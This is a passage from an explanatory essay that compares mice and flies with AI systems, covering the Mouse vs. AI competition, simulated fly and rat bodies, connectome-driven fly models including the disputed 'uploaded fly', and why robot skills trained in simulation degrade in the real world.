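Newer experiments set a higher standard than those using one fixed maze. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes eight mice that learned four mazes in turn, taking fewer unnecessary steps in each as they gained experience. The researchers designed one maze so that heading straight for the goal would work badly and knowing how the paths connected would help. A program that had memorised one route would have to start again in each new maze.

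Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues tested mice in a rearrangeable labyrinth (*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, 2026). The mice learned a complicated route within a few rewards, and computer models suggested that they had learned much of the layout before finding any reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the two regions usually thought responsible for this kind of learning, also learned the route. They took longer, mainly because they explored less efficiently.

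Mice can evidently learn a labyrinth without the hippocampus or parts of the neocortex. This makes Shor's calculation harder to repeat with mice, because those are the obvious regions to count when choosing a share of the brain.

### Mouse vs. AI

The closest match between an animal's task and a machine's comes from a 2025 competition. Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025), in *Mouse vs. AI*, trained mice to play a video game and then invited AI researchers to build programs that could play it too. A metal plate held each mouse's head still while the animal ran on a foam ball floating on air. Turning the ball moved the mouse through a virtual landscape of trees, grass and moving shadows, shown on three screens. The mouse earned a drop of water if it reached a grey object, about as bright as its surroundings, within five seconds.

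The programs saw the same landscape in greyscale pictures of 86 by 155 pixels and controlled how fast they moved forwards, moved sideways and turned. The main contest tested how well they coped when the view got worse. Entrants could train their programs in clear scenes and in fog, but the organisers also tested the programs in three other conditions, which were kept secret. The score was the average of a program's mean success rate and its success rate in its worst condition, so a bad failure in one condition counted heavily.

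The organisers' own example programs often failed when the view changed, while the mice continued to do well. The winning entry did much better than those programs. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.4%, the average of 96.8% and 94.0%. It describes the second number as success under altered conditions generally, not in the worst one. The network had only two layers for processing the picture, plus one component that filtered the results and another that adjusted for changes in brightness.

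Larger networks did worse. A 24-layer network succeeded 81% of the time under standard conditions but only 51% when the view changed, apparently because it had learned the training scenes too closely. Training a four-layer network on altered pictures, a common way to prepare networks for unfamiliar conditions, lowered its score from 87.7% to 59.8%.

The winner probably succeeded more often than the mice. Schneider and colleagues say that expert mice routinely exceeded 70%, but mice had to reach 70% to count as experts, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an average. The organisers' figures for mice in each condition come from only three animals. A mouse can also miss the target because it runs too slowly or isn't thirsty enough, the same difficulty Shah raised about the bees.

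The mice had a much harder test of adaptability than the programs, which had already practised in fog. According to the website of the competition, Mouse vs AI, the mice trained only in clear scenes, and their success dropped modestly when conditions got worse. They took about 13 sessions of 20 minutes, or roughly four hours, to become experts. The winning network trained for 1.75 million steps, although this took only six to eight hours on a computer. Testing whether the network could adapt as well as a mouse would require training it in clear scenes alone.

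A separate contest measured how well a program's internal activity could predict the activity of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. Pham and colleagues won this too, but with a different network, which had 16 layers and about 13 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The network that was best at the game was therefore not the best at predicting the mice's neural activity, which supports Feather and colleagues' complaint that similar behaviour can come from quite different mechanisms.

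### What a matching score shows

A machine that scores as well as a mouse on this game has reached mouse level by the single-task criterion. The score is evidence that the game doesn't require a mouse's brain, since a network with two visual layers can play it, but we can infer very little from it about what else the network can do.

We could infer much more about an animal from the same score. If a mouse finds the target in fog, we can assume that it can also groom itself and run from a cat, because we know from watching other mice that nearly all healthy ones can. A trained network's skills don't come in a predictable set like this. The winner of Mouse vs. AI takes a grey picture as input and outputs three speeds, so its developers would have to change and retrain it before it could attempt the dark labyrinth.

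A more informative test would give one system several of these tasks in a row, with no retraining by its developers in between. It could play the foraging game, learn a new labyrinth, and then attempt detours and hidden-food problems. Researchers could give individual mice the same series. If the system did as well as the mice, that would be much stronger evidence of mouse-like learning than several systems each doing well on one task. The test would also cost far less than a month of testing outdoors.

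Even this would leave out most of the ethogram, including building nests, caring for young and interacting with other mice. It would also leave out movement. The mouse on the ball had to coordinate four legs to reach the target, while the program only had to send three numbers to the game.

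## What can simulated flies and rodents do?

Researchers have also built physics simulations of fly and rat bodies. A program has to control every joint to move these bodies around, which the winner of Mouse vs. AI did not have to do. Simulated flies can now walk, fly, groom and find food, and a simulated rat can copy a real rat's movements. Each simulation reproduces only a small part of what the animal does, and its designers usually supply some of that behaviour themselves.

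Researchers control such a body in two main ways. Some train an artificial neural network to move it as the animal would. Others copy the wiring of a real brain and use the copy to send the commands.

### Training a simulated fly

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) describe flybody, a simulated fruit fly that walks and flies. They took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and reassembled 67 of them on a computer. The model's joints can move in 102 independent ways. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how gravity, contact and joint forces move each part.

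They trained its controllers by imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, in this case a real fly. The training loop works like this:

1. Researchers film real flies and extract the path of the body and the positions of the legs or wings.
2. At each moment, the network receives the model's sense of balance and of its own joints, plus a command for where the body should go next.
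3. The network sends a signal to each joint, and MuJoCo calculates the resulting movement.
4. The program awards a reward, which is higher the closer the model is to the real fly.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to earn more reward. A second network, the critic, helps by learning to predict how much reward will follow each action.

A common form for such a reward is

reward = exp(−(d/s)²)

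where d is the distance between the model and the animal, and s is a tolerance that the researchers choose. A perfect match earns 1, an error equal to the tolerance earns 0.37, and an error twice as large earns only 0.02.

The walking controller learned from about 64 minutes of film and needed roughly a billion simulation steps. For flight, the researchers had only 53 seconds of film, in 272 short trajectories, and they kept 56 of those for testing. A built-in generator produced a steady wingbeat that the flight network adjusted, so the network did not have to discover how to flap.

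On recordings it had not trained on, the walking model placed its feet in patterns close to those of real flies. The flying model made sharp turns much as real flies do, although its path diverged slightly afterwards. Vaxenburg and colleagues then trained another network to steer the flight controller by sight. Using this network, the model kept a steady height over bumpy ground and flew along a winding trench.

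This is good evidence that a network can learn to move a fly's body. But the researchers gave the model a path to follow when it walked, so it never had to choose whether to walk, feed or hide. The body also has motors instead of muscles and rigid wings instead of flexible ones. Vaxenburg and colleagues adjusted their simplified model of the air until the fly could hover, though it still flew well when they changed those settings by 20%. They also fitted the body to grooming postures from video, which shows that the body can reach those positions but not that a controller can make it groom.

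NeuroMechFly, another widely used body, is based on X-ray scans of a fly. It has 87 joints and simulated vision and smell. Its walking controller is largely hand-designed, and researchers can train a second controller on top of it to steer the fly towards a goal.

### The virtual rat

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained one network to control a simulated rat in four tasks: jumping gaps, foraging in a maze, climbing out of hilly terrain and tapping a ball twice with the right delay. The rat's body has 67 bones, based on measurements of seven laboratory rats. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* used the same body to study detours and shortcuts. According to that paper, a controller receives 148 numbers about the joints at each step and returns 38 torques.

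In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind trained a neural network to control a virtual rat so that it imitated recordings of real rats walking, rearing and grooming. The Decoder reported that the network's activity predicted the activity of real neurons accurately, and better than measurements of the real rat's movements did. This suggests that the brain regions containing those neurons, like the network, compute the forces a movement needs.

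The team later found that a software bug had dropped some spikes from the brain recordings. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Author Correction*, with 2,654 neurons in the striatum (up from 1,249) and 1,177 in the motor cortex (up from 843), and reached the same conclusions.

The 2024 virtual rat has the same main limitation as flybody. It copies movements that a real rat has already chosen, and the researchers put off giving it tasks of its own until later work. It also simulates a rat, which weighs more than ten times as much as a mouse, so it is only indirect evidence about mouse-level AI.

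### How a brain map becomes a program

A **connectome** is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 50 million synapses.

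Two newer connectomes also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female, and another team mapped a male. With these maps, researchers can follow a signal from a sense organ to the neurons that drive the muscles.

A map does nothing until someone adds rules for how the neurons behave. Most of the fly models use a simple rule, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

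τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is its incoming signal. The signal fades over about 5 milliseconds (τₛ), while the voltage changes over about 20 (τₘ). The neuron fires when v reaches −45 millivolts. Shortly afterwards, g in every neuron it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the firing neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. Software predicts each neuron's type from the microscope images. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at the same moment.

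The rule uses the number of synapses in a connection to estimate its strength, because a connectome does not record strength directly. Even the synapse counts are uncertain. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, counted 41.8 million synapses in the female and 124 million in the male, although the two had similar numbers of neurons. Flies of one species are unlikely to differ that much, so much of the gap probably comes from how each team detected synapses.

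These connectomes also leave out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between neurons. One of these helps a fly jump away from a predator. A large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the jump, but it supplies only 0.5% of the chemical synapses onto the neuron that drives the jumping muscle. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) found that these synapses were too few to make the muscle neuron fire. The neuron fired once they added a connection by hand to stand for the electrical one.

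The models usually leave out hormones, hunger and most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond over minutes or hours. A simulated fly would therefore react to sugar the same way whether or not it had just eaten. The models also don't learn unless researchers add a rule for it.

### What the fly's wiring does without training

Minnick and colleagues ran a model of 172,433 neurons from the female fly, keeping the settings of an earlier brain model. They tested 15 pathways whose purpose biologists already knew. A pathway passed if stimulating it had the expected effect and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the wiring. Seven passed, including those for tasting sugar, rejecting bitter food and detecting an approaching object. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input.

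Smell worked less well. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the model, every odour activated 68% of them. Minnick and colleagues got a realistic response only after they cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

They then connected the network to NeuroMechFly and placed 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% when they rewired the network. Weakening certain synapses while the fly foraged, as dopamine does in real flies, made it avoid an odour that it had approached before.

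Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and did not conclude that the wiring itself produced navigation, although the original result had looked like strong evidence for this. In the original experiment, a hand-written rule slowed the legs on the side where the odour was stronger, which turned the fly towards it. The network controlled this rule through a single number, the "valence", which measures how attractive the odour is. Muñoz Arias fixed that number at +1 and ran the test again. The table shows the average number of sources reached, out of 32.

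| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with valence fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Smell-learning area disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the number fixed, a shuffled brain found food as well as an intact one. When Muñoz Arias switched off the hand-written rule, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. The learned avoidance probably reached the body through the same number. The rebuild scored lower than the original, and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, so it is not an exact copy. But it reproduced the large difference between intact and shuffled networks, so the explanation for that difference is convincing.

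Muñoz Arias also ran both whole-nervous-system connectomes with fewer built-in rules. Sugar on the mouthparts made the simulated fly extend its proboscis in every run, and pushing a leg joint produced a reflex that resisted the push. The reflex persisted under 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors. But the fly could not stand, and it tipped over when it tried to use all six legs. In the air, it tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second. It flew only with flybody's trained flight controller, which the connectome could steer.

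These results bear on a disagreement about how much detail a brain model needs. A commenter on the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that brains tolerate a lot of error, and that in larger brains the wiring matters more than the properties of individual neurons. Another replied that random errors may cancel out, but one missing chemical signal can change how the whole brain behaves, as a tiny dose of LSD does. Muñoz Arias found both tolerance and sensitivity to error. The feeding response survived when he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but almost disappeared when he shuffled how many synapses each connection had.

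### Training can hide a poor brain model

If the wiring alone can't make a simulated fly walk, researchers can train the missing parts. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout of a network, then trained the network on successful runs of flybody's existing controllers to start walking, walk straight, turn and fly. A network of this kind can control a simulated fly's body well, but the result does not show that the fly's wiring was necessary.

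Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team made this point by connecting the wiring of a nematode worm, which has only about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body. They trained another network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who said the work suggested that other researchers should test, as a control, whether a randomly connected network can do the same thing.

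### The "uploaded" fly of 2026

Brunton's team posted their result two weeks after Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly. The fly walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae and then eats, while dots representing its brain flicker beside it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". The announcement, carried by Human Progress as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

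A **brain emulation** is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity from its measured structure. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited system, which joins an existing model of the fly brain to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read the activity of a few neurons and translated it into commands. Two of these neurons steered the fly, another set its forward speed, and others started grooming or feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

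Controllers that could already produce walking then moved the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's model contained none of them. The model did include a visual system, but Eon called its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Earlier work had shown that the brain model could predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. But a video can't show how much the model contributed, and Eon did not report results with shuffled wiring. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that by this standard the older brain models were partial uploads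 too.

Eon says in its technical account that its results do not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. Philip Shiu, the company's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model was not a "full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### Mouse brains

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion synapses. The team had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger than the mapped piece, which does not control any muscles.

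Also in 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They had no complete wiring map, so they estimated much of the wiring from data on cell types and on how brain regions connect. The simulation shows that a supercomputer can run a model of that size. The simulated cortex had no body, so it produced no behaviour that an ethologist could score.

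### How to judge a simulated animal

A simulated animal can look right without being a good model. Data & Society's *Simulated Flies* (2026) follows a computational biologist who trains networks to predict what a fly will do next. A network can get 99% of the movement signal right by repeating the last moment. For example, if a fly walks at 2 centimetres a second and a camera films it at 100 frames a second, the fly moves 0.2 millimetres between frames. In a dish 5 centimetres wide, a program that always predicts "no movement" would be wrong by 0.4% of the dish's width.

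A better test is to compare the network with that simple program:

skill = 1 − (network's error / error from repeating the last frame)

A skill of 0 means that the network has learned nothing useful, even if its predictions seem accurate. It also helps to predict several seconds ahead, or to separately score the moments when the fly changes its behavior. A fly courting another may stay nearly still for a long time and then suddenly chase, and a network that fails to predict the chase could still have a very low average error.

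In one of Rachel's clips, a simulated fly passes through a real one. The simplest explanation is that her network predicts movement without any physics, so nothing stops two bodies from overlapping. The real fly also couldn't see the simulated one, so it had no reason to move away. Because real flies react to each other, adding a simulated animal to a recording of real ones can't properly test courtship or fighting.

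Biologists can sometimes tell Rachel's simulated flies from real ones, and programs trained to spot the difference do better, so the flies would probably fail a strict version of the embodied Turing test. Rachel rated her field's confidence that it knows how to train a network that behaves like an animal at 50 out of 100, and its confidence that it knows how to find out what the network gets right at 10.

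A highly accurate model may also explain little about the brain. Mathis and Mathis, in *Joint modelling of brain and behaviour dynamics with artificial intelligence*, point out that a model could read an animal's behaviour from its neural activity with 99% accuracy by a method that no brain could use. Such a model would still be fine for controlling a prosthetic arm.

For connectome models, the most useful check is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the behaviour persists. A few shuffles are not enough. Muñoz Arias often compared the real network with five shuffled ones, and if the wiring made no difference, the real network would have the highest or lowest score of the six a third of the time. He therefore relied mainly on results that appeared under several kinds of shuffling or in both flies. The odour experiment shows that researchers also need to shuffle the wiring with the hand-written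 rules switched off, because otherwise they may be testing only the number the rule takes as input.

### How much of the repertoire simulations cover

The table below uses the nine functions from the earlier bee and mouse ethogram. The standard is generous, since a function counts if any simulated fly or rodent has performed some version of it in a physical body.

| Function | Simulated fly | Simulated rat |
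|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Walks to food and extends its proboscis | Collects rewards in a maze |
| Navigation | Flies along a trench | Takes detours and shortcuts |
| Nest building | Does not apply | No |
| Grooming | Brushes its antennae | Copies recorded grooming |
| Escape | No, only a signal to take off | No |
| Courtship | No | No |
| Care of young | Does not apply | No |
| Social signalling | No | No |
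| Learning | Learns to avoid an odour | Learns routes |

By this count, simulated flies cover four of the seven functions that apply to them, and simulated rats cover four of nine. No single system does all four. Minnick and colleagues' fly forages, navigates and learns but doesn't groom, while Eon's fly forages and grooms but doesn't learn.

The share of ethogram entries is much lower, because each function contains many behaviours. Brushing the antennae is one of several grooming actions, and reaching a fixed odour source is only a small part of foraging. The simulated behaviour in the escape row is also far from complete. Muñoz Arias's model of the male fly's nervous system signalled take-off whenever a dark disc approached, but it was connected to a body that could walk and not fly. The flying body was a separate model.

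The social rows of the table are almost empty for the simulated fly and rat. Simulating courtship properly would require at least two animals that can perceive and respond to each other, but most of this research has simulated one animal at a time.

### Is "insect-level in simulation" a fair description?

"Insect-level in simulation" is a fair description of particular skills, but not of any simulated fly as a whole. A trained controller can make a simulated fly walk or fly along a chosen path much as a real fruit fly does, so it roughly meets the single-task criterion for those movements. The commenter who thought in 2021 that simulated robots might be on a par with insects was judging mainly by movement, which is still what the simulations do best.

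The description would be even less accurate for a honeybee. None of these models builds comb, feeds larvae or performs a waggle dance.

Emulating a fly would be a different achievement from building a machine that can do what a fly does. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares emulation to running an old console game on a laptop. If the program reproduces the console's hardware faithfully, the game will work even in levels that nobody has tested. Similarly, a faithful emulation of a fly should court and escape without anyone having programmed it to. An engineer who builds a machine to match the fly's behaviours has to provide each one, or a way of learning it, but can ignore how a fly's brain works.

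Even if an emulation succeeded, its simulated world could be too simple for most of the fly's behaviour. That world would need realistic air, smells and other flies before anyone could see whether the emulation behaved normally. The emulation would still need a physical body to meet the repertoire criterion.

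## Why is a behaviour harder in the real world than in simulation?

A controller that walks well in a simulated body may fall over on a real robot. Roboticists call this loss of performance the **reality gap**. It arises partly because simulators get some of the physics wrong, and partly because they give a robot help it can't have in the real world. Engineers can now close most of the gap for walking, but much less for handling soft or cluttered objects.

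### What simulators get wrong

Many simulation errors arise when two objects touch. A real fingertip flattens slightly against a cup, and the cup may stick, slip and stick again. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain that simulators save computing time by treating contact as a single point or a small spring. A simulated hand may therefore hold a cup with a grip that would let a real one fall.

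Soft materials add further errors. Real cloth stays still in a gripper until the pull on it exceeds the limit of friction. Many simulators smooth over that sharp limit, and Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FabricBench*, show that the simulated cloth then creeps out of the gripper at a speed of

v = ε(1 − √(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the pull as a fraction of the friction limit, and ε is a small speed set in the simulator. At half the limit, the cloth slides at 0.29ε when it should not move at all. Designers can slow the creep by exaggerating the friction, but then the cloth clings to the gripper when it opens. Other simulators attach the cloth to the gripper whenever it closes nearby, so a robot can succeed without really gripping anything.

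Moving air is hard to simulate because turbulence is chaotic. Two gusts that start out almost the same soon differ, so even a perfect model could not predict exactly how a gust will push a small flying robot.

Sensors and motors also behave worse than their simulated versions. Simulators often add random noise of a constant size, while real noise depends on what the robot is doing. *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026) reports that a depth camera on a gripper became much noisier as it approached the cloth, which is when the robot most needed it. Motors weaken as the battery drains, and they respond late. A robot running at 4 metres a second covers 8 centimetres during a delay of 20 milliseconds. Parts also wear, so a robot that matched its simulator when new may not match it a few months later.

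Some events are missing from simulations because nobody thought of them or knew how to simulate them. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) mentions feet tangled in vegetation, ground that gives way and cluttered surroundings, all of which a wild mouse could encounter in one night.

Training can make a simulator's errors matter more, because a program that learns from rewards will exploit any mistake in the physics that raises its score. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two controllers for the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The controller that handled harder terrain in simulation failed all five attempts at a real course with two platforms and a downward ramp, while the other, which had learned to save energy, succeeded in four. The first controller also exceeded the robot's operating limits far more often, so it may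 have relied on movements the real robot could not make.

### Help that only a simulator gives

A simulated robot that falls off a ledge can start again at once, undamaged. Its designers can even restart it from the exact position and speed it had when it went wrong. A real robot that falls may need repairs, and a mouse that falls in front of a cat may be killed.

Simulated robots can also practise in large numbers. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 8,192 simulated copies of the Go2 at once. If each copy walks for an hour, the controller gains almost a year of experience.

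A simulator has exact values for everything in its world, such as the friction under each foot, and can use them to calculate a reward at every step. A real robot has to estimate these values from its sensors, as well as whether it has succeeded. For example, a robot learning to build nests outdoors would need some way to tell a good nest from a bad one.

### How engineers transfer a controller

The most common remedy is **domain randomisation**, which trains a controller in many versions of the simulated world so that the real world seems like just another version. It works like this:

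1. Engineers list the properties they are unsure about and choose a range for each. Wu and colleagues varied friction from 0.5 to 1.5, motor strength by 20% in either direction, and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.
2. For each practice run, the program picks a random value from every range.
3. The controller attempts the task in that world and earns a reward.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the controller to raise its average reward over all the worlds.

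In symbols, training looks for the controller π with the highest value of

E[J(π, ξ)] ≈ (1/N) × Σ J(π, ξᵢ)

where ξ is one random set of physical values, J is the reward that the controller earns with those values, and N is the number of sets sampled.

Engineers have used the method since about 2017. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a network grasped unfamiliar objects 92% of the time in simulation and 80% of the time on a real robot.

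Frey and colleagues point out that a controller trained to maximise its average reward across many simulated worlds learns a compromise that is not ideal for any particular robot or place. The average can also hide rare failures, since a controller that fails completely in 1% of the worlds loses only about 1% of its reward.

The choice of what to vary matters too. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained a robot arm to press a bell. It succeeded in 3% of real trials with no variation in training, 12% when the lighting was varied, 37% when the height of the table was varied, and 50% when five factors were varied together.

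Varying object positions more widely in training may help only up to a point. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot that had to put a banana on a plate succeeded in one of ten real trials when the objects stayed in fixed positions during training, five when their positions varied within a 20-centimetre range, and four with a 30-centimetre range. The two wider ranges differ by only one trial, and both also came with more demonstrations, so only the overall improvement is informative.

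**System identification** instead makes one simulated world as accurate as possible. Engineers send the same commands to the robot and the simulator, then measure how far apart the results are:

error = (1/T) × Σ ‖simulated state − real state‖²

where T is the number of moments compared. They adjust the simulated masses, friction and motors until the error is as small as possible. Fitting the motors this way was an important step in getting simulation-trained controllers to walk on real robots. But no choice of friction will make a rigid block behave like a sock. If the model is wrong in kind, engineers can train a network to predict the simulator's errors and correct them.

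With **online adaptation**, the controller estimates the properties of its surroundings while it moves. In a common version, a teacher network receives the true friction and load during training, and a student network learns to estimate them from the robot's recent movements. Only the student runs on the real robot. Wu and colleagues' student network used the last five sensor readings, covering about a tenth of a second.

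A **learned world model** is a network that predicts what the sensors will read after each action, so a controller can use the predictions to practise or plan. *Learning to unfold cloth* trained a controller with such a model in simulation, and it unfolded real cloths in 74% of trials with no further training. Other systems had reached 82% and 86% in similar experiments, so the world model gave no clear advantage.

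Engineers can also train on real data. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026), a Go2 learned several ways of walking, each from at most ten seconds of recordings on a flat indoor floor. It then walked on bricks and grass. The recordings showed an expert that could already walk, so the method only copies an existing skill. Real data is slow and expensive to collect, so many teams mix a little of it with a lot of simulation.

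### Which behaviours transfer

Legged walking transfers well from simulation to the real world. The Go2 robot trained by Wu and colleagues stayed on its feet in 18 of 20 trials when someone pulled it sideways with 80 to 100 newtons. It got over a 30-centimetre obstacle in 17 of 20 trials and climbed all 85 steps in a test on smooth tiled stairs. Three other simulation-trained controllers climbed only 12 to 24 of the steps and never got over the obstacle, so good transfer depends on the method.

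The robot also completed all its outdoor trials, including those on sand and ice, although it had trained only on rigid terrain such as slopes and stairs. This shows that a controller can sometimes cope with ground that its simulator did not model. Flying skills can also transfer from simulation to the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulation-trained drones have beaten human champions at racing, though a race course is very different from a windy meadow.

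Walking suits simulation partly because it depends so much on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure in advance. It also tolerates small errors, since a foot that lands two centimetres off target usually still supports the robot. Wu and colleagues' robot used no camera, so it did not need realistic simulated images.

Handling objects is harder. Jin and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials with real robot arms on five tabletop tasks. Their controllers first learned by copying simulated demonstrations. Some then improved by trial and error in simulation, with or without domain randomisation. The first three columns of figures show success on the real robot, and the last shows how the best controller did in unfamiliar simulated conditions.

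| Task | Copying only | With trial and error | With randomisation as well | Best controller in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 0% | 37% | 51% | 60% |
| Place an empty cup | 7% | 35% | 51% | 87% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0% | 10% | 16% | 72% |
| Stack two bowls | 21% | 59% | 65% | 68% |
| Pick up two bottles | 0% | 27% | 31% | 67% |
| Average | 6% | 33% | 43% | 71% |

The remedies made a large difference on every task, but the remaining gap varied greatly. The robot stacked bowls almost as well in reality as in simulation, while its success rate with the hammer fell from 72% to 16%. It is therefore risky to predict how well one behaviour will transfer based on how well another did.

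*FabricBench* reports tests of π0.5, a general robot-control model, on six tasks with soft objects, including flattening T-shirts and carrying bags. The model averaged 77% in simulation and 60% on real robot arms, with 20 real trials for each task. It folded a T-shirt in 36% of simulated trials and 35% of real ones. A small gap between simulation and reality therefore doesn't show that a robot can do a task, because it may fail often in both.

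Clutter also makes real-world grasping harder. In *AdaClearGrasp* (2026), a robot hand trained in simulation retrieved its target in 63 of 90 real trials. It succeeded 90% of the time when there were few objects but only about half the time in the densest scenes. Objects in a pile hide one another, and a finger that reaches for one may push another.

*When Does Touch Matter?* (2026) reports that a robot hand with touch sensing succeeded in 24 of 25 grasps, compared with 14 for one that used only vision. It also describes a rebuilt version of an earlier vision-only controller, which scored 50% in simulation. On the real robot, this version kept pushing down into the table until the researchers used the emergency stop. The rebuilt version may have lost something that made the original work, but its score in simulation did not reveal the danger.

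### Are better simulators closing the gap?

Some recent results suggest that better simulation would solve most of the problem of handling soft objects. In *SimWeaver*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a cloth simulator using the measured stiffness, weight and friction of real fabrics. They trained robot arms on 200 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The arms had an average success rate of 91% on five real tasks with soft objects, including plastic bags, with 23 trials per task. When the researchers changed how the scene looked, the arms still grasped silk every time, while the success rates of controllers trained on real robots fell to between 9% and 70%.

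Results in clutter have also improved. *DemoGrasp* (2025) reports over 80% success in cluttered scenes, both in simulation and on a real robot. *T(R,O) Grasp++* (2026) reports 85% and 82% with two robot hands. These rates are much higher than AdaClearGrasp's in its densest scenes, although the piles and the rules for success differed.

*FabricBench*, a later paper from much the same team as *SimWeaver*, reported weaker results. It also used a detailed cloth simulator and 200 demonstrations per task, and π0.5 had already learned from large datasets recorded on many robots. The test therefore combined better simulation with real-world data, but the real-world average was still only 60%. The drop from 91% is most likely because the tasks were different and probably harder. No model *FabricBench* tested flattened badly crumpled T-shirts in more than 14% of trials.

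The *SimWeaver* result also depended on training adjustments that the researchers had fitted to the colour errors of their own cameras. Without these adjustments, success on all five tasks fell to zero. Jin and colleagues found that more realistic graphics helped up to a medium setting but made little difference beyond it.

The gap between simulation and the real world is closing for many single tasks, partly because simulators have improved. But the tests that show this cover objects and conditions that researchers chose and prepared for. Marshall and Barron argue that robots trained on large datasets become unreliable in situations the data doesn't cover, where a foraging animal spends much of its time.

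### Why 99% is not enough

Even an excellent success rate can be too low for a machine that has to live like an animal. If a machine succeeds on each trip with probability p, and the trips are independent, its chance of completing n trips in a row is

chance of no failures = pⁿ

A machine that succeeds on 99% of foraging trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row. At a success rate of 99.9%, the chance is 90%, and at 91%, roughly *SimWeaver*'s average, it is about one in 12,500.

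The table applies the formula to longer periods. It assumes that a honeybee makes 10 foraging trips a day for three weeks, and that a mouse makes 20 trips a night for the 30 days of the specimen mouse test. Both trip rates are illustrative.

| Number of trips | 99% per trip | 99.9% per trip | 99.99% per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 210 (the bee) | 12% | 81% | 98% |
| 600 (the mouse) | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |

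An animal that must live for weeks therefore needs at least 99.9%, and the mouse in this example needs more. According to The Transmitter, a mouse that raids a pantry day after day is far beyond the most sophisticated robots. A robot that can raid the pantry once may still be far from able to do it every night for a month.

Each trip also has several steps. A bee-like robot might have to take off, find a flower, land, collect pollen and fly home. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes only about 95% of its trips, and its chance of completing 100 trips in a row is less than 1%.

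The formula is too harsh in one respect, because most failures don't kill an animal. A bee that misses a flower can try another. What matters is how often a failure is one that it can't recover from:

chance of surviving a trip = 1 − f(1 − r)

where f is the chance that something goes wrong and r is the share of failures from which the machine recovers. A machine that fails on 1% of trips but recovers from nine failures in ten survives 99.9% of them. Teaching a robot to get up after a fall may therefore do as much good as making it fall ten times less often.

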